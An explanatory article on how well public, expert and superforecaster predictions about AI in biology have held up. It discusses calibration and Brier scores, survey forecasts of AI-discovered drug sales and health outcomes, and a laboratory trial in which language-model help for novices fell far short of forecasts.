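# How accurate are public and expert expectations of AI in biology?

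## What calibration means and how biological research proceeds

Biologists use artificial intelligence to predict protein shapes, propose new drugs and DNA sequences, plan experiments and interpret the data. Some leaders of AI companies predict that AI will cure all diseases in the near future, while sceptics expect a modest gain in productivity at most. Researchers have begun to collect such expectations as numbers and compare them with results, so they can now assess how accurate some forecasts were.

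Forecasters have so far overestimated AI's abilities in biology in some cases and underestimated them in others. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, assigned novices a series of laboratory tasks and gave about half of the novices access to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would finish the core tasks, but 5.2% did. For novices with only the internet, the forecast was 12% and the result was 6.6%. Forecasters underestimated AI's performance on tests, however. Most participants in the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* thought AI would not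 match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments on paper until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

One trial and one test are weak evidence that people generally overrate AI at the laboratory bench and underrate it on tests. Forecasts of test scores are also sometimes accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, median forecasts were close on four general AI tests, in areas such as mathematics and programming, but were 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, a cybersecurity test.

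### Calibration, accuracy and bias

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) defines it over a series of past forecasts: among all cases given a probability of about 0.80, the event should have happened in about 80%. Accuracy is how close the forecasts came to what happened, and calibration is only part of it.

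Bias is a consistent error in one direction. Someone who repeatedly gives AI milestones a 60% chance of being reached on time, when only 30% are, is biased towards expecting too much. Another forecaster might give some events a 90% chance and others a 10% chance, when the first group happens 70% of the time and the second 30%. That forecaster is also badly calibrated, but because of overconfidence rather than bias for or against AI.

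The usual measure of accuracy for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that does not happen scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, and one who gives the same event 30% scores 0.09. Answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25, which is a useful baseline for judging other forecasts.

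Because the error is squared, a forecaster's best strategy is to state their real belief. If the true chance of an event is q, the expected score for a stated probability p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. With a true chance of 30%, a forecaster who says 30% gets an average score of 0.21, while one who exaggerates and says 80% gets a worse score of 0.46. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

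Perfect calibration is possible without knowing which events will happen. Suppose that 10 out of 100 drug candidates will succeed. A forecaster who gives every candidate a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better), but these forecasts don't help anyone choose which drugs to back. A second forecaster who gives 50% to a shortlist of 20 that contains all ten successes, and 0% to the rest, is also perfectly calibrated but averages 0.05. The second score is better because of discrimination, the ability to tell events from non-events. Dimitriadis and colleagues split the average score so that miscalibration and discrimination are separate terms.

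The Brier score works poorly for very rare events. Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. If no such outbreak happens, a forecast of 0.3% will score 0.000009 and a forecast of 1% will score 0.0001. Both scores are nearly perfect, although the second forecast is about three times the first.

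### Medians, quantiles and single misses

Many questions about AI in biology have a number or a date as the answer, such as the share of novices who finish a task or the year a drug wins approval. Forecasters can answer these questions with quantiles. For the share of novices, a 10th percentile of 5%, a median of 15% and a 90th percentile of 40% mean that the forecaster sees a one-in-ten chance that the share is below 5%, an even chance that it is below 15%, and a one-in-ten chance that it is above 40%. If the forecaster is well calibrated, the true answer should fall below the stated 10th percentile about a tenth of the time across many questions.

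Percentile forecasts can also be scored, with a penalty that depends on the direction of the miss. In the standard version, the penalty for a 90th percentile is 0.1 for each point the result falls below the stated value and 0.9 for each point above it. If the stated 90th percentile is 40%, a result of 5% gets a penalty of 3.5 and a result of 75% gets a penalty of 31.5. Both results are 35 points away, but the second penalty is larger because the forecaster had given a result above 40% only a 10% chance.

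A group's median forecast is the middle of its members' forecasts, with half above and half below. It can hide wide disagreement. For the outbreak in 2028, the group median was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, a 200-fold spread. A group median also doesn't show how sure anyone was. Among the people who expected 27% of the novices with AI to succeed, one with a 10th percentile of 4% had allowed for the actual result of 5.2%, while one with a 10th percentile of 20% had not.

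This is why a miss on one question shows neither good nor bad calibration. Events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance must fail to happen one time in five. Even over ten such forecasts, luck matters a lot. If ten independent events each have an 80% chance, six or fewer will happen about one time in eight. With real data, the result can also depend on how the forecasts are grouped. Dimitriadis and colleagues sorted three months of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, by stated probability into nine, ten or eleven groups. The three groupings gave drastically different pictures of how well calibrated the same forecasts were, which is part of their case for a method that picks the groups automatically.

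Having 77 people forecast the laboratory trial also doesn't help much, because whatever made that one trial harder than one of them expected made it harder than the others expected too. The standard methods for calculating error bars on calibration assume that cases are independent. Parry and colleagues decline to draw definitive conclusions from a single noisy result about which kind of expertise helps.

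### Hope, approval, belief and forecast

A person may hope that AI will cure Alzheimer's disease, disapprove of companies training it on patients' records, believe that chatbots already give good laboratory advice, and estimate a 15% chance that an AI-designed Alzheimer's drug will win approval by 2035. These attitudes can vary independently, though it is easy to lump them together as "optimism about AI". Only the last can be given a Brier score, because it assigns a probability to a specific event by a specific date. With resolution criteria (written rules that decide whether the event has happened), anyone can check it in 2035.

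A belief about what AI can do now can be checked today if someone has measured that ability. Such beliefs also change with experience. In the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) asked participants in weeks 2 and 8 about the usefulness of language models. Belief that the models were helping fell among participants who had them, while belief that the models would have helped rose among those who did not. A survey of the general public includes both people who have language models and people who do not, and most of them have never tried to use a chatbot in a laboratory.

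Hope and approval are not predictions, so neither is an error, however the technology turns out. Someone can strongly want AI-designed medicines and still expect few of them, or oppose AI drug design because they expect it to work.

If 60% of survey respondents say that AI is likely to speed up cures, that figure is the share of people who hold this view, not the probability that it will happen. If every respondent put the chance at 55%, all of them could truthfully answer "likely", and the headline figure would be 100%.

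### The stages of biological research

Claims about AI in biology often don't specify which stage of research they concern, though success proves very different things at different stages. A new drug usually goes through the following stages.

| Stage | What people do | What they learn | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer prediction | Choose a target in the body and propose candidates | Which candidates are worth making | Language models, structure predictors, generative design models |
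| Making the design | Produce the DNA, protein or chemical | Whether the design works as a physical sample | Language models for instructions; automated laboratories |
| Test in cells | Expose cells to the candidate | Whether it has the intended effect in a dish | Language models and image analysis for reading data |
| Test in animals | Dose mice, rats or other species | Signs of harm and benefit in a whole body | Models that predict toxicity |
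| Phase 1 trial | Dose a small group of people, often healthy | Which doses people tolerate | Language models for paperwork and for finding suitable patients, in all three phases |
| Phase 2 trial | Treat a moderate number of patients | First evidence that it works, and at what dose | As in phase 1 |
| Phase 3 trial | Compare it with a placebo or existing treatment in a large group | Whether the benefit holds up and outweighs the harm | As in phase 1 |
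| Approval | A regulator reviews the evidence | Whether doctors may prescribe it | Language models for drafting and searching documents |

Biologists call the work at the top of the table *in silico*, meaning that it is done entirely on a computer. Work with cells, DNA and chemicals happens in a wet lab. Success at one stage suggests, but does not establish, that the next stage will succeed. The predictive validity of a model, cell or animal is how well its results predict what will happen in patients.

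The AI tools differ as much as the stages do. Language models, which are trained on text, answer questions, suggest hypotheses and write instructions. As "agents", they also run software through many steps with little supervision. Structure predictors such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold take a protein's sequence and return its likely three-dimensional shape. Generative design models do roughly the reverse. The user specifies a property, and the model returns new proteins, molecules or DNA sequences that might have it. The laboratory trial concerned language models advising beginners, so its result and AlphaFold's success at predicting protein shapes are not evidence about each other.

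Much of the early work follows the design-build-test-learn cycle, in which engineers of biological systems propose a design, make it, measure it and use the measurements to revise it. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) places the largest effect of AI at the design step, where tools can generate thousands of candidate molecules in days, a job that would probably take researchers years. The build step turns the digital design into a physical thing. Automated laboratories, or foundries, speed up building and testing, but the National Academies describe them as built for particular purposes, expensive and still in need of a lot of human input. A useful design typically takes many cycles, so AI can save time by making each cycle faster or by reducing the number needed.

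Parts of that account are out of date. It draws on the AI of 2024, so its conclusion that language models cannot reason well applies to older systems. Language models are also starting to be applied to the learn step. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. The cycle itself has not changed, and it covers only laboratory work, not human trials. A company that learns in phase 3 that a drug does not work cannot quickly adjust the molecule and repeat the trial.

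### Tacit knowledge

Building and testing are hard to automate partly because they depend on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. For example, reading a good recipe book is not enough to make someone a chef. *The cultural transmission of tacit knowledge* traces the idea to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell".

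Laboratories depend on unwritten knowledge more than their published methods suggest. According to *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology*, a protocol (the written procedure for an experiment) is often specific to one laboratory or even one researcher, and newcomers learn it by reading the text and having someone show them. With the text alone, they run into ambiguities and unstated steps. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes personal knowledge, which a scientist may not be aware of having, from communal knowledge, which a team builds up together and tends to lose when it splits up.

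When a novice with a chatbot fails at the bench, the chatbot may have given bad advice, even if a lack of tacit knowledge seems the obvious explanation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts of the laboratory trial and found that the models often gave bad advice on a step that participants did entirely on a computer. Some of the failures that looked like a lack of hand skills began at that step. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The distinction matters for forecasting because advice can improve with the next model, while novices' hand skills probably improve more slowly.

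### Who counts as an expert

"Experts" in this field can mean at least four groups. Laboratory biologists know what goes wrong in experiments. Biosecurity specialists study how people might misuse biology and how to prevent it, and some have never run an experiment. AI researchers know how fast the models are improving. Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, and they need no background in biology or AI.

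The groups overlap, and surveys draw on them in different proportions. Parry and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Of the 46 experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity survey, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab biology, 24% in biosecurity only and 17% in wet-lab biology only, so its "median expert" figures come mostly from people with both kinds of expertise. The same institute runs LEAP, a large panel on the future of AI. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, LEAP has more than 330 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, and 60 superforecasters. Biology is not among those fields, so when LEAP's experts forecast a medical breakthrough, most of them are probably outsiders to the medicine, much as a virologist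 is an outsider to the training of language models.

The LEAP superforecasters earned their reputation in geopolitical tournaments, on questions with many precedents and fairly quick answers. It is unclear how much of their skill carries over to cell culture or clinical trials. A few rounds of scored forecasts in biology would be better evidence of that than their record on elections and wars.

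## What the public, AI experts and superforecasters expect

AI experts and the public gave similar forecasts for AI-discovered drugs' share of drug sales in 2030, but the experts expected a much larger share in 2040 than the public did. The forecasts come from *Wave 2* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's second survey of its LEAP panel, which covered AI in science. In August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the US public answered it.

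The experts were 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared the four groups across LEAP's first three surveys and found few differences. Only 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant, which is close to what chance would produce. LEAP did not recruit biologists as a group, so they might still disagree with all four groups.

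The public sample is also unusual. Murphy and colleagues recruited mainly people who had been highly engaged in the institute's earlier projects, some of which ran for weeks. They weighted the answers to match the US population on age, education, income, party and other traits, but this doesn't correct for participants taking forecasting more seriously than most Americans do. Members of the public could win a prize for accuracy, and their median time on each survey was 29 minutes, about twice the length pollsters usually aim for. To check whether low effort might explain differences between the public and experts, the researchers compared members of the public who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly. Neither group systematically expected more AI progress than the other.

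### Sales of AI-discovered drugs

The institute asked what percentage of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2027, 2030 and 2040. According to Murphy and colleagues, the question covered drugs discovered with AI methods that became available after 2022, but people disagree about what "AI-discovered" means, and some forecasters assumed a broader definition.

The median expert expected 1.6% in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. The groups' forecasts for 2040 were as follows.

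| Group | Median forecast for 2040 | Middle half of the group's forecasts | Typical forecaster's own 25th to 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 15% | 7% to 30% | 10% to 23% |
| Experts | 25% | 10% to 50% | 10% to 43% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 15% to 70% | 21% to 80% |

The third column shows how much people within a group disagreed. A quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least half of sales, and another quarter expected 10% or less. The disagreement was already large for 2030, with the middle half of the expert forecasts running from 2.2% to 10%.

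For 2027, the public was more optimistic than the experts, at 2.5% against 1.6%. For 2030, Murphy and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' central forecasts. Individual forecasts overlapped a lot. Counting ties as half, a randomly chosen member of the public would have a higher forecast than a randomly chosen expert about 60% of the time for 2027, and a lower one about 64% of the time for 2040.

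The public expected the share to grow sixfold between 2027 and 2040, while experts expected it to grow about sixteenfold. One possible reason is that fewer members of the public know how long a drug takes to reach the market, which would make their 2027 forecast too high. They may also expect AI to improve less. Both explanations are guesses, because the institute's summaries of people's reasoning cover only experts and superforecasters.

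The last column of the table shows how sure people were of their own forecasts. The typical member of the public thought there was an even chance that the 2040 share would be between 10% and 23%. That is a narrow range for an outcome 15 years away in an industry most people don't follow. The typical superforecaster's range was more than four times as wide. The public looks overconfident given how uncertain better-informed people were, although wider ranges are not always better.

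Nobody can score the 2040 forecasts yet. The public's median will be the closest if the share is below 20%, the experts' if it is between 20% and 35%, and the superforecasters' if it is above 35%. The 2027 forecasts are the first that anyone can check, once that year's sales figures are in. The experts will have been closer if the share is below about 2%, and the public if it is above that.

### Why forecasters disagree about drugs

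Forecasters who gave low numbers for 2027 mostly argued that there was too little time. One wrote that approval takes more than ten years and that no AI-discovered drug appeared to have started a phase 3 trial at the time. This argument is strong for 2027, because a drug can't be sold until it has finished its trials. It is much weaker for 2040, when a drug designed in 2026 could plausibly be on the market even if development gets no faster. Forecasters who gave high numbers expected AI to shorten the process through faster design cycles and simulations that streamline trials, and some noted that regulators can move much faster in an emergency.

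They also disagreed about the early trial results. Those with high forecasts cited a higher success rate for AI-discovered drugs in phase 1 safety trials. Several with low forecasts replied that the early candidates had done well in phase 1 but only about average in phase 2, the first test of whether they work. If that is right, AI may be good at finding safe molecules but no better at choosing their biological targets.

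Many forecasters who gave high numbers for 2040 argued instead that AI would be a standard tool by then. One expected it to be "fully embedded in how drug discovery is done". Sceptics thought that the pharmaceutical industry adopts new methods slowly and would need at least a decade to change. Both arguments are about how widely AI will be used. If every large company uses AI routinely by 2040, 80% of sales could come from drugs that count as AI-discovered, even if the industry produces no more good drugs than it does today. A forecast of 80% would then be right, but patients would have gained nothing. The superforecasters' 45% is therefore not necessarily a prediction of more or better medicines.

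Several people with low forecasts suggested that AI might mostly produce treatments for rare diseases, which could matter a great deal to the patients without adding much to total sales. Sales are very uneven, so a single bestseller could change the result a lot. Some people with high forecasts gave this as a reason for allowing for very large shares.

A few forecasters expected the US government to loosen the rules for approving drugs, while others expected its disruption of the Food and Drug Administration to slow approvals.

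According to Murphy and colleagues, the 2040 drug question was the only one in the first three surveys on which superforecasters expected more from AI than experts did. Superforecasters expected less AI progress than experts in 26% of comparisons and more in 4%. It isn't clear why drugs were the exception. Superforecasters may have thought harder about how the question would resolve (their median time per survey was 90 minutes, compared with 44 for experts) and concluded that a loose definition would include most new drugs. They may also be more impressed by AI's potential in chemistry.

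### AI in medical papers

The institute also asked what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would be "AI-engaged" in 2030, using the method of an earlier study that put the share across the three fields at about 3% in 2022. For medicine, the median expert forecast 30% and the median member of the public 24%. The middle half of the expert forecasts ran from 20% to 50%. The number of AI-engaged papers in these fields had grown 8- to 14-fold over the 37 years to 2022, so experts expected a similar proportional increase in eight years.

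Forecasters who gave high estimates for medicine noted that researchers already use AI to read medical images, analyse genomes and search health records. Those who gave low estimates cited privacy rules and the many papers that report observations of patients, for which they thought conventional statistics work better.

Many forecasters also objected to the measure itself, and gave low numbers because they doubted that a paper's abstract would reveal whether its authors had used AI. As AI becomes ordinary, authors may stop mentioning it, as they stopped mentioning computers. If so, the measured share could level off while actual use keeps rising, and a forecaster who correctly expected nearly universal use would score badly. The measure also counts a paper in which AI made the central discovery the same as one in which it did a routine analysis. A rise to 30% would show that AI had spread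 through medical research, but not that the research had become faster or better.

### Deaths and life expectancy

A later LEAP survey, from June and July 2026, asked about health outcomes, which are closer to what most people care about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, forecasters predicted these outcomes twice, once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress.

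Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expected these diseases to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Superforecasters and the public also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but by a smaller margin.

The median expert expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years with slow AI progress and 95 with rapid progress, compared with 79 in 2023. Life expectancy rose by about 13 years in the 77 years from 1946 to 2023. Over the next 77 years, the rapid forecast implies a gain of 16 years, only about a quarter faster than the post-war trend, and the slow forecast implies a gain of six, less than half as fast as the trend. Both forecasts fall far short of the cure for all diseases that some leaders of AI companies have talked about.

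Many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would do much to reduce deaths from the three infectious diseases in the near term. They thought poverty and weak health systems were the main reasons so many people still die of them. Several thought AI could help by reducing poverty, so a person can expect AI to save a million lives a year and still be sceptical about AI in biology.

These forecasts will be hard to score, even in 2050. At most one of the two assumptions can turn out to be true, so nobody will ever observe the number of deaths under the other. The gap of about 1.1 million deaths is therefore an opinion about cause and effect that no single outcome can confirm.

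### The "rapid progress" scenario

The public appeared more optimistic than the experts on a question about AI progress in general in LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI independently develops new cures for cancer, finishes years of research in days or weeks, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer. The average answer for that scenario was 26% among the public, 23% among experts and 14% among superforecasters.

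The institute first reported these figures as the probability of rapid progress, but it had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. In comments on the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, a critic compared this to treating a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote as a 55% chance of winning.

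The difference can be large. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% to choose it if progress is slower. The expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22%. A second forecaster is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 22% of panelists to be easily impressed and choose "rapid". If the institute scores answers by squared error, both forecasters should answer 22%, even though only the first thinks rapid progress is possible. Under absolute error, the first forecaster should answer 5%, because that is the most likely result.

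The institute asked experts to predict a vote among panelists because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, while a vote gives a definite number to score. After the criticism, it corrected both the paper and the announcement. The corrected version is that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario.

The new wording describes the question accurately, but the institute can't find out how respondents understood it when they answered. Its researchers had treated the answers as probabilities, so it seems likely that many respondents did too. The 26%, 23% and 14% are probably a mixture of people's own probabilities and their guesses about a vote, so it would be a mistake to quote any of them as the chance that AI will cure cancer by 2030. Cancer cures were also only one part of the long "rapid" description,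 and a respondent could choose it as the best match without expecting every part to come true.

### Do vivid scenarios raise the public's estimates?

A story about cancer cures may make people imagine success, while a dry question about percentages of drug sales may make them cautious. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Murphy and colleagues looked at 68 forecasts from 14 questions where a higher or lower answer clearly means more or less AI progress. The public expected less progress than experts in 71% of the forecasts and more in only 21%. The rapid scenario was one of the exceptions.

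But sales of AI-discovered drugs in 2027 were another exception, and that question isn't vivid. The Technological Richter Scale, from the same survey, is a counterexample in the other direction. Forecasters used it to compare AI's impact by 2040 with that of past technologies. Experts gave a 32% chance that AI would matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, while the public gave only 22%, even though the question is sweeping and there are no statistics to look up.

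The 2026 health forecasts are also evidence against the idea that dramatic scenarios carry the public away. When the institute told people to assume rapid AI progress, the public changed its forecast of deaths by less than the experts did.

There are several other ways to explain the public's higher answer on the rapid scenario:

- **Even splitting.** People who are unsure how to divide 100% among three options tend towards a third each. The public's 26% is closer to a third than the experts' 23%, and the superforecasters' 14% is the furthest away.
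- **Guessing about experts.** The question was about how panelists would vote. A member of the public who thinks that AI experts are prone to hype could expect many of them to choose "rapid", whatever happens.
- **The other options.** Some critics thought that even the "slow" scenario required a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher. Someone who accepts that as the slow case may find the rapid one less far-fetched.
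- **Different dates and subjects.** The scenario was about AI's abilities in 2030, across many fields. The drug forecasts were about sales, which come years after the ability to design a drug.

I­n my view ­

a gap of three percentage points, on a question that many people probably misread, is too little to support a theory about vivid scenarios. An experiment could settle it. Researchers would pick one event, such as the approval of an AI-designed cancer drug by 2035, and randomly assign people to read either a bare description of it or a story about a patient whom the drug saves. Both groups would then give a probability for the same event. If the story raised the public's probabilities more than the experts', the theory would have real support.

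### Approval of AI in medicine

Opinion polls show a much wider gap between experts and the public than the forecasts do. In a 2025 report from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, 84% of AI experts and 44% of the public expected AI to benefit medical care over the next 20 years. Murphy and colleagues point out that Pew asked for opinions about AI's impact without tying them to measurable outcomes.

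Someone may expect AI to produce many new drugs but think that patients won't be able to afford them, or that hospitals will use AI to cut staff. That person could forecast high drug sales and still tell a pollster that AI won't benefit medical care. This may partly explain why experts and the public were 40 points apart in Pew's survey but gave nearly the same forecasts for drug sales in 2030.

LEAP has found a similar pattern. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 70% of superforecasters, 58% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years. Superforecasters were the most favourable, although in the earlier surveys they had usually expected less AI progress than experts.

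### Whether expectations fall with experience

The novices in the laboratory trial became less confident over the eight weeks that language models were helping them. Other people may also lose enthusiasm for AI as they use it, but the novices used only one generation of models on a few tasks, and working biologists may have had a very different experience.

The general expectations of LEAP's experts have risen. The institute repeated the Technological Richter Scale question in April and May 2026, about nine months after first asking it. On this scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Among the experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point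 of their first answer, 15% raised their answer by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

The public may have been slower to notice recent progress, or less impressed by it. The question was about AI's effect on society as a whole, so the rise doesn't show that anyone has become more optimistic about biology in particular.

In a 2022 survey by the same institute, before the release of ChatGPT, both experts and superforecasters significantly underestimated how far AI would progress by 2025. Forecasters who have learned from that may now be raising their estimates for good reason. But the 2022 forecasts were about what AI systems can do. Drug sales also depend on trials, regulators and patients, so forecasters could overestimate sales even if they underestimate AI progress again.

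## Forecasts compared with a laboratory trial of AI assistance

Active Site's trial is the best test so far of expectations about AI assistance in the laboratory, because 77 people gave numerical forecasts before they learned the result. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 beginners in the Boston area, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so they were not representative of the public. Of these participants, 76 were randomly assigned to a group with ordinary internet access. The other 77 could also use the best models of mid-2025 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off. Earlier hands-on studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer.

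Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff trained them in safety and told them what to produce, but not how. They worked alone and could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had made them.

Of the five tasks, the three "core" ones were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Together they represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. The other two were a micropipetting warm-up (measuring tiny amounts of liquid) and an extra RNA quantification task. The success rates for individual tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*.

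| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row shows the main result, which Hong and colleagues had chosen in advance as the measure of success. Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (P = 0.759). If AI made no difference and the same nine people would have finished in either group, random assignment would put at least four of them in the AI group about 76% of the time. The result is therefore unsurprising if AI doesn't help with these tasks, but it would also be fairly unsurprising if AI helped a bit.

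### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

With only nine successes, the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. Hong and colleagues had chosen its size on the assumption that 18.8% of novices would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. Far fewer did, so the trial lost much of its statistical power. By their calculation, a trial of this size would have had a 36% chance of finding a significant difference if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled the odds.

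The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

Cell culture is more informative because many more people succeeded at it: 53 of 77 with AI and 42 of 76 without. The P value was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, with a P value of 0.025. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. These results are the trial's best evidence that AI helped, but they are easy to overstate. Hong and colleagues tested only for a benefit, and a test that also allowed for harm would give P values roughly twice as large. They also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, which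 made it more likely that at least one result would pass the threshold by chance.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model assumes that AI has similar but not identical effects on the tasks, so the estimate for a task with few successes draws on results from the others. For a typical task of this kind, it estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 and an 85.5% chance that it is above 1. The estimate for the core tasks together is 1.32, even though fewer people with AI finished, because the model includes results from the separate tasks and the AI group did better on four of the five.

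The pooled figure depends on the assumption that AI has a similar effect on each task. If AI helps a lot with growing cells and not at all with assembling DNA, an average of 1.4 understates its effect on the first task and overstates its effect on the second.

Hong and colleagues also split the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The AI group was ahead on 21 steps and behind only on the final step of molecular cloning. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so a few extra people who do well can raise the figures for a whole task. Under a model that allows for this, the chance that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

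Mid-2025 models probably gave novices modest help. The trial's results are consistent with no help at all, and they nearly rule out that the models tripled novices' chance of succeeding at a typical task.

### What the forecasters got wrong

Parry and colleagues asked the superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists in their survey what share of each group of novices would finish the core tasks. The table compares their median forecasts with the trial's planning figures and the result. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

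| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Trial's planning figures | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall forecast for novices without AI was too high, but bad luck could explain the miss. If each novice had the forecast 12% chance of finishing, five or fewer out of 76 would finish about 9% of the time. The overall forecast for novices with AI was too far off for luck to explain. If each had the forecast 27% chance, the probability that four or fewer out of 77 would finish is about one in a million. Even at the 16% forecast by the superforecasters, who came closest, the probability is less than half a percent.

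A forecaster could separately misjudge how capable novices are and how much AI helps them. The virologists mostly misjudged the novices. They expected more than four times as many people to finish without AI as actually did. But they expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, from 30% to 40%, which is almost exactly the increase the pooled model estimates for the core tasks. Superforecasters expected the rate to double. Comparing ratios of medians is crude, and in percentage points the virologists expected a slightly larger gain than the superforecasters did (10 points against 8). Still, it would be wrong to say that the virologists had the most inflated expectations of AI.

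The trial's designers were no better at predicting its results. Their planning figures came from pilot simulations of the tasks, and the figure for novices with AI was as far off as the virologists' forecast. These figures were used to calculate sample size and may not have been their best guesses. Still, the designers assumed AI would help most with molecular cloning and least with cell culture, and the opposite happened. For cloning, they assumed that 58.5% of novices would succeed without AI and 85.5% with it, but the results were 18% and 16%. For cell culture, they assumed 53% and 58%, and the results were 55% and 69%.

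### Why the virologists did worst

The virologists' baseline may have been so high because experts forget what beginners don't know. A virologist who has cultured cells for years no longer notices most of the decisions involved. The beginners whom virologists have watched were also mostly students with a supervisor at hand, while the novices in the trial had nobody to ask. This explanation is a guess, and the designers' figures are some evidence against it, since the designers had thought about unsupervised novices for months and still expected too many to succeed.

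Inexperience with forecasting is another possible reason. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have succeeded in the past, and there were useful base rates here. People who must pass several hard stages in a row usually fail at one of them. Hong and colleagues also cite evidence that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments. A virologist may not know these things, or may not think to apply them.

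The difference between the groups could also be partly chance, because 17 virologists are a small sample. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else and got P values of 0.065 for the forecasts with AI and 0.179 for those without. The evidence for the superforecasters' lead over the two expert groups was weaker still, with P values of 0.239 and 0.727. None of these is significant by the usual standard. The researchers also repeatedly drew random samples from their respondents, and the order of the three groups stayed the same in more than 75% of them. They call the order robust, which seems too strong because it may have changed in almost a quarter of the samples.

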